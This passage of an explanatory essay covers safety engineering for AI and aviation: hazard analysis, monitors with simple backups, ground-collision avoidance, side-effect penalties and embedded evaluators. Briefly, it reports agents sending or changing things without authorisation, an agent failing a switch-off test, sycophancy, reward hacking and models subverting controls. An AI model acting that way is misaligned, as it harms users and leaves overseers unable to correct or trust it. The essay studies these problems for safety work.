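Developers can learn more from less testing if they choose difficult conditions, as Volvo did when it simulated the Tempe crash. Hazard analysis is one way to identify those conditions. Tests based only on the written requirements can't show that a requirement is missing, so Prokop recommends realistic trials with abnormal conditions and random inputs.

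Testing still finds things that analysis misses. In Goseva-Popstojanova and Hamill's data, analysis uncovered almost half of all problems and testing 38%, but testing found slightly more of the safety-critical failures, 40% against 35%. Some requirements become apparent only in use. Lutz and Mikulski write in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems* that engineers on complicated projects such as spacecraft keep discovering requirements after deployment, however good their initial process was.

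### Applying the methods to machine learning

STPA can also be adapted to systems that learn. In *From Silos to Systems* (2024, since revised), Rismani, Dobbe and Moon tried it on three: an insulin controller under development in Canada, a warning system for infections in premature babies in the Netherlands, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. Their control structure included the teams that collect data and train models, so choosing a label or a training set counted as a command that could be unsafe.

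The infection warning system shows why this helps. It is supposed to alert doctors before they suspect sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Rismani and colleagues identified a hazard in the training data, which might contain information that existed only because a doctor already suspected sepsis. For example, if doctors order a certain blood test when they are worried, a model could learn to treat the test as a sign of sepsis. It would look accurate on past records but warn doctors only after they had noticed the problem themselves. The pneumonia model made a similar mistake about asthma.

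They also found that the same software can have different places in the control structure at different hospitals. If doctors are free to ignore the alarm, it is a source of information, but if the hospital requires them to act on it, the alarm in effect determines what they do, and a false alarm is more dangerous. A test of the model's accuracy would give the same result in both hospitals.

Rismani and colleagues add a class of causes that conventional STPA seldom covers, in which retraining, updates or new uses outpace existing safeguards. Their study shows that experts can apply the method to learned systems and get a sensible list of hazards, but not that the list is complete or that using it prevents harm. The lead author carried out all three analyses, and the researchers acknowledge that the results depend on the analyst's views and choices.

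Researchers have also tried hazard analysis on more general models. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, found that the method can identify causes that a less structured analysis may miss. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies the method to a tool that uses a language model to help with hazard analysis. It treats the language model, the checks on its output and the engineer on call as controllers. The hazards identified in the paper include a tampered system description that steers the analysis, rules for the model that change between runs, and a report emailed with known errors still in it. Each leads to a requirement, such as blocking a report until someone has resolved its errors. These requirements would make the tool easier to trust, but they don't establish how many real hazards it finds.

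### Systems with no fixed operating domain

One could reasonably object that nobody can list all the conditions in which a chatbot might be unsafe. An insulin pump has one purpose, and a car company that follows ISO 21448 can at least specify the roads and weather its cars are meant for, but people use chatbots for homework, legal advice and conversations about suicide.

*Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Kroll and Berzins, 2022) notes that the specification of a learned system lies partly in its training data, so engineers may have no explicit statement of correct behaviour to check the system against. The data are also finite, but a system can usually meet an unlimited number of situations in the real world.

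This is a good argument against claiming to have completed a hazard analysis of a general-purpose model, but a weaker one against starting the analysis, because STPA begins with losses, and these can be few even if the model's uses are endless. If the loss is a user's suicide and the command under study is the chatbot's advice to seek help, the advice could be missing. It could be harmful in context, such as when it sends a teenager to a parent who is abusing them. It could come only after hours of conversation about methods, or the chatbot could stop giving it as the conversation gets longer. The last possibility suggests testing safeguards in very long conversations. OpenAI promised to strengthen its safeguards for such conversations only after Adam Raine's parents had sued. An analyst could have thought of that test without predicting what any particular user would say.

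Rismani and colleagues found "use of the image generator" too open-ended to analyse, so they narrowed their analysis to how an artist makes and publishes a storyboard. They could then see who controlled the prompts, the filters and the decision to publish. But we can learn little from an analysis of storyboards about someone who uses the same model to fake a photograph.

Making the system obey a requirement is harder than finding it. The pump's designers can put a fixed limit on the total dose in any four hours, which will hold whatever the learned software recommends. Kroll and Berzins describe this as defining bounds within which any learned behaviour is safe, but warn that the assumptions behind such bounds can be hard to validate. For example, four units may be safe for an adult but fatal for a small child. A chatbot rule such as "never encourage someone to stop a medicine they need"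 cannot be enforced by limiting a number. The developer has to train the model to follow the rule, or add a second program to detect violations, and either can fail on an unfamiliar sentence.

Companies that build a narrower product on a general model have an easier task. A pharmacy's chatbot could refuse to plan any change to a prescription and pass the question to a pharmacist. Its designers could also work from a list of drugs that are dangerous to stop suddenly, including epilepsy drugs. A general chatbot will get the same questions and needs the same requirement, even though medicine is only one of thousands of subjects people ask it about.

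## Limiting the harm when the specification is still wrong

Even a good hazard analysis can miss something, so engineers also add barriers, which stop a hazard from becoming an accident. The US Department of Defense standard *System Safety* (2012) ranks types of barrier from most to least effective. The examples here are from other fields.

| Barrier | Working example |
|---|---|
| Remove the hazard | Airships use helium, which cannot burn, instead of hydrogen |
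| Limit the system's power | Uber's test cars returned to the road at no more than 25 mph, with less than a third of the energy they would have at 45 |
| Add an interlock or a device that intervenes | A valve releases gas before the pressure can burst a tank |
| Warn people | Airliners compare their position with a map of the terrain and tell the pilots to pull up |
| Rely on procedures and training | Surgical teams go through a checklist before they operate |

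The barriers near the top also require less foresight. Helium protects an airship from sparks nobody thought of, and a relief valve works regardless of what raised the pressure. A checklist covers only the items on it.

*Safety* uses a pressure tank to show why making a part more reliable may not make a system safer. Thicker walls make the tank less likely to burst, but if it does, it may burst at a higher pressure and cause a bigger explosion. A more accurate model can have the same drawback if people respond to its accuracy by giving it more power and removing the checks around it.

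Procedures can work well. Haynes and colleagues (2009) introduced a surgical checklist in eight hospitals around the world, and the death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%. But when Urbach and colleagues (2014) studied 101 hospitals in Ontario that had adopted checklists, the death rate had fallen only from 0.71% to 0.65%, which could have been chance. The Department of Defense says engineers should avoid relying on procedures and training alone where a hazard could kill. Boeing did roughly what the department advises against when it relied on pilots to counter MCAS.

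### A simple controller behind a complex one

Aviation engineers often can't prove that a complex controller is safe, but they may be able to prove it for a simple one. In run-time assurance, the complex controller flies the aircraft while a monitor checks where its commands would lead. If the aircraft is about to leave a set of safe states, the monitor gives control to a simple backup. ASTM International's standard F3269 describes this method.

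*Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Lui Sha, 2001) gives the Boeing 777 as an example of a simple controller backing up a complex one. The plane's normal flight-control software was new and sophisticated, and its backup used control rules from the 747, which had been flying for over 25 years.

The backup must be able to recover the aircraft from any state where it might take over. The monitor also needs to fail independently of the complex controller. Suppose the controller makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours and the monitor misses one error in 1,000. If their failures are independent, an error gets through once in a million hours. But if a tenth of the controller's errors come from an assumption the monitor shares, the monitor misses all of those, and an error gets through about once in 10,000 hours.

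Programmers often make the same mistakes even when they work separately. John Knight and Nancy Leveson (1986) had 27 people write programs from the same specification and ran each program on a million test cases. The programs failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. A monitor based on the same flawed specification as the controller is likely to be even worse at catching the flaw.

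### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is one of the best-documented monitors of this kind, although it usually monitors a human pilot. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) reports that flying a working aircraft into the ground accounts for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. Pilots may do this because they are disoriented, distracted or unconscious from the force of a turn.

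The system keeps predicting the path the jet would take if it rolled upright and pulled up hard. It compares that path with a digital map of the terrain and takes control when the path would only just clear the ground. Suppose a jet is diving at 200 m/s at an angle of 45°. A 5 g pull-up follows a curve with a radius of about 1,000 metres and loses about 300 metres of height. If rolling upright takes a second, the jet loses another 140 metres. The system can therefore wait to take control until the jet is about 440 metres above the ground, plus a safety margin.

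Air Combat Command, which runs the Air Force's fighter units, says the system "should only activate when required to prevent ground collisions". Fighter pilots often dive steeply and fly low on purpose. If the system pulled the aircraft up too early, it could ruin an attack or cause another kind of accident, and pilots might switch it off. Defence Blog notes that the pilot can also override it.

Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that testers flew about 1,600 automatic recoveries before the Air Force adopted Auto GCAS. The Air Force began fitting the system to F-16s in September 2014, and within months it pulled a pilot out of a steep attack "at the very last possible second". An undated Air Force Research Laboratory page, *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, counts 13 pilots saved in 12 incidents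 on its page *Auto GCAS*. Before the system was introduced, DefenceTalk reported a projection that it would save 10 people over the F-16's remaining life.

The laboratory and Lockheed Martin both helped develop the system, and some of the pilots might have recovered without it. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes a trainee who probably would not have, because the trainee was unconscious when the system pulled the aircraft up.

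Auto GCAS can wait until the last moment because it can calculate that moment and because climbing is nearly always safe. Uber's software also waited before braking, but by the time it was ready to act, it could no longer prevent the collision. A chatbot has no response that is nearly always safe, and nobody can calculate the last message at which a different answer would save someone who is stopping an epilepsy drug. A monitor for chatbots therefore has to intervene early, which causes more false alarms.

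### Why people come last

People miss more failures when automation seldom fails. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had volunteers do two manual tasks in a flight simulation while watching an automatic system that was supposed to correct engine faults. The volunteers noticed about 33% of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, compared with about 82% when its reliability kept changing. Volunteers who only had to watch the system caught nearly all of its failures.

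Drivers who watch the road can still fail to prevent a crash. Victor and colleagues (2018) had 76 people supervise a very reliable self-driving car on a test track for half an hour, after telling them about its limits. The car then failed to avoid an object in its lane, either a stationary car or a bag. Twenty-one people (28%) crashed while looking straight at the object, apparently because they expected the car to avoid it. A camera that tracks the driver's gaze, like the one Uber installed after the Tempe crash, would not have detected a problem.

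Making automation more reliable can therefore make the whole system less safe. Suppose a system fails once in 1,000 hours and its operator catches 90% of the failures, so one gets through every 10,000 hours. An improved version fails once in 5,000 hours, but the operator now trusts it and catches only a third of the failures, so one gets through every 7,500 hours.

People can deal with problems that no designer anticipated. On the Lion Air flight the day before the crash, the crew and an off-duty pilot worked out how to stop software they had never heard of. But it took them more than three minutes, so people are better at stopping slow problems than sudden ones.

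### Penalties for side effects

Machine-learning researchers have tried to build caution into the score that an AI system is designed to maximise. They penalise a robot for actions that make later outcomes impossible, so that it will avoid breaking a vase even if nobody mentioned vases.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) penalizes an agent for making states of the world less reachable than they would have been if it had done nothing. The penalty is the average loss of reachability across all states. Breaking a vase makes every state with that vase intact unreachable, and breaking a hundred vases incurs a larger penalty than breaking one.

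Attainable utility preservation, introduced by Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, uses goals instead of states. The designer gives the agent some extra goals, which can be random, and penalises it for changing how well it could pursue them:

*adjusted reward = task reward − λ × average of |Vᵢ(action) − Vᵢ(nothing)|*

Here *Vᵢ* is the most the agent could still score on extra goal *i* after taking the action or doing nothing, and λ sets how strong the penalty is. Suppose a path through the vase earns 1.00 and a path around it earns 0.95. If breaking the vase changes the extra goals' values by 0.2 on average and λ is 0.67, the first path's score falls to about 0.87. The agent goes around the vase, as long as the longer path changes those values very little.

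The formula compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, because other comparisons give the agent bad incentives. If the penalty measures change from the starting state, the agent may stop a person from eating sushi, since eating it is irreversible. If it measures change from a world where the agent never acted, an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt may collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break.

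Turner and colleagues tested their method in five small grid worlds. In one, a person paced across the agent's path. An ordinary agent walked into the person, but the penalised agent went around, although its reward included no term for people. The penalised agent behaved as intended in all five worlds, compared with two for the ordinary agent and three for an agent using an early form of relative reachability. But the penalised agent had a perfect model of its world and looked nine steps ahead. A version without such a model failed a test of whether it would let itself be switched off.

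In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli used a much larger game with billions of possible states. In its hardest task, the penalised agent earned 111% of an ordinary agent's reward with 39% of the side effects. In another task, it avoided only a quarter of the side effects. When the penalty was too strong, the agent stopped moving.

A more serious limitation is that a penalty strong enough to prevent rare deaths could easily stop a robot from working. For the delivery robot scored only on travel time, a death on the faster route is so unlikely that the penalty for one would have to exceed 20,000 minutes before the robot took the safer route. If delivering a parcel changes the extra goals even a thousandth as much as a death does, every delivery then adds a penalty of 20 minutes, which is longer than the trip itself.

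The method also gives weight to a person only for the difference they make to the agent's options, so the agent may protect a crate as carefully as a pedestrian.

### Constraints and language-model agents

Designers who know what they want to prevent can use a constraint instead. In constrained learning, the agent maximises its reward while keeping a separate measure of cost below a limit:

*maximise expected reward, subject to expected cost ≤ limit*

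Setting a limit on harm avoids having to choose an exchange rate between deaths and minutes, but the limit usually applies to an average. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) trained simulated robots to move around hazards, with a limit of 25 on the average safety cost per run of 1,000 steps. Agents trained without the limit largely ignored the hazards. Some methods kept the cost close to the limit but earned less reward, and one often exceeded it. Agents also break the limit while they are learning, which is acceptable only in a simulator. A hard limit needs something outside the learner that can block any single action, like the cap on an insulin pump's dose.

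Constraints have carried over to language-model agents better than general side-effect penalties have. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) trained a small model to carry out computer tasks and penalised it for each command that a rule marked as destructive. Such commands fell from 3.7 per task to 0.7. The model solved only about a tenth of the tasks with or without the penalty, so this is weak evidence about more capable agents. In a separate test that trained on the penalty alone, the model learned to do nothing useful. The method also covers only actions that somebody has written a rule against.

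Research on general penalties has made less progress. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapted attainable utility preservation to language-model agents by replacing the extra goals with scores from a group of overseers. But most work on side effects in these agents has been about testing, according to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026).

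AI agents still take actions that users have not authorised. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 models 201 office tasks, such as forwarding a colleague's email when two emails had the same subject. In 15.2% of runs, the agent changed or sent something without authorisation. The rate ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. When a request was ambiguous, the models acted without asking in 38.8% of runs, despite an instruction to ask. Newer models may do better, and an unauthorised email is rarely dangerous, but the same behaviour would be more dangerous in an agent that handled prescriptions.

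### How aviation learns from accidents and near misses

A failed barrier can still provide information for the next design. Under international rules, air-accident investigations exist only to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can subpoena evidence. Manufacturers and airlines help establish the facts but don't write the analysis. Nobody can use the board's conclusions as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, which gives witnesses less reason to hide mistakes.

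Near misses are more common than accidents, but usually only the people involved know about them. In December 1974, a TWA flight approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had narrowly avoided the same accident on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

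The Aviation Safety Reporting System followed in 1976. Pilots, controllers and others send reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes their names before sharing the information. If someone reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the FAA will generally not fine them or suspend their licence, though this doesn't cover accidents or crimes. NASA has received more than two million reports.

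People choose whether to report, so the totals can't show how often something happens. Reports also help only if someone acts on them. In November 2018, after the first 737 MAX crash, a captain used the system to call the plane's manual "inadequate and almost criminally insufficient", but the report did not prevent the second crash. The Dallas Morning News reported the captain's complaint in March 2019.

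AI companies have legal deadlines for reporting some serious incidents. Confidential near-miss reports would add cases where someone prevented the harm, such as when a chatbot helps a person plan to stop a vital medicine and a pharmacist intervenes. The company may have the only record of the conversation, and the pharmacist may not know a chatbot was involved.

### Assessors inside AI companies

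In 2026, AI companies began letting outside assessors work inside them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught problems like the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. GPT-4o's sycophancy, which OpenAI's launch tests missed, gives this argument some support. An outsider who saw the new reward signal during training might have asked for a test for flattery.

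Anthropic announced in October that it had started giving "employee-like access" to staff from METR, which had investigated that attack (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six METR employees use the company's equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes (*Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). OpenAI followed in November with embedded assessments by four organisations (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Apollo Research has six people there for four months (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026), and Transluce has a six-week project (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

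These assessors can find a problem before anyone is hurt, which accident investigators usually can't. But they are less independent than the NTSB, because they need the company's agreement to get access and the company can limit what they publish. METR could freely give its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to withhold information that could help other developers. METR was allowed to disclose that this evidence had been redacted, so readers at least know how much they have to take on trust.

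Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's choice of assessors but argues that the scheme gives them less than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised. Anthropic says in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there are no standards yet for what embedded assessors should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them.

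The first projects also cover only part of the problem. Apollo Research is looking for models that subvert the controls on them. Transluce is examining how well OpenAI's tests detect manipulation and reward hacking, which is closer to the chatbot cases. None of the projects announced so far investigates a death.

### What caution costs

Delay can also kill people. *The Enemy of Good*, by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves (2017) of RAND, modelled allowing driverless cars once they were 10% safer than human drivers and waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Allowing them earlier saved more lives in nearly all the scenarios, and in some it saved hundreds of thousands more over several decades. Waymo's record suggests this concern is realistic.

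Suppose a new system would save 1,000 lives a year, and adding an independent monitor would delay it by six months. The delay would lead to 500 deaths. Suppose also that a hidden fault could kill 20,000 people before anyone corrected it, and that the monitor would prevent this. The delay is then worthwhile if the chance of such a fault is above 2.5%. A designer rarely knows that chance, but a reasonable argument for delay has to show that it is high enough to outweigh the deaths caused by waiting.

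The objection is strongest against waiting for near-perfect safety, and weaker against barriers that take little time to add. A company can release a system to a few users first, or limit its speed, and learn from real use while fewer people are at risk. The objection also holds only if the new system is safer than what it replaces. The original 737 MAX was not, and pilots could have kept flying the older 737 while Boeing added a second sensor check to MCAS. Sometimes the barrier is itself the lifesaving system, as with Auto GCAS. Engineers had tested early forms of it decades before the Air Force adopted it, and pilots died in the meantime.

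### Certifying machine learning for aircraft

Aviation regulators are introducing machine learning in stages. Under conventional certification, engineers must trace software back to written requirements, but nobody can match each number in a neural network to a requirement.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) addresses this through learning assurance, which requires developers to define the operating domain, show that the training data represent it, and test whether the model performs well on new data. EASA's March 2024 guidance covers systems that assist people (level 1) and systems that work with them as a team (level 2), and leaves more autonomous systems (level 3) for later. In November 2025, EASA proposed turning this approach into formal specifications in a consultation document, NPA 2025-07.

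The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) sets out principles and plans rather than detailed requirements. It recommends gaining experience with low-risk uses before moving to more critical ones. It also distinguishes systems that stop learning before they enter service from those that continue to learn. The first kind fits existing certification better because learning doesn't change the software after regulators have assessed it.

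Starting with systems that people supervise limits the software's power, but it relies on people to notice rare mistakes. EASA partly addresses this in its guidance by asking developers to consider how people will understand and work with the system. Neither agency's machine-learning guidance would have applied to MCAS, because engineers wrote its rules by hand. For systems like MCAS, the US Congress passed a law in December 2020 that requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about software that can move an aircraft's controls without a pilot's command.
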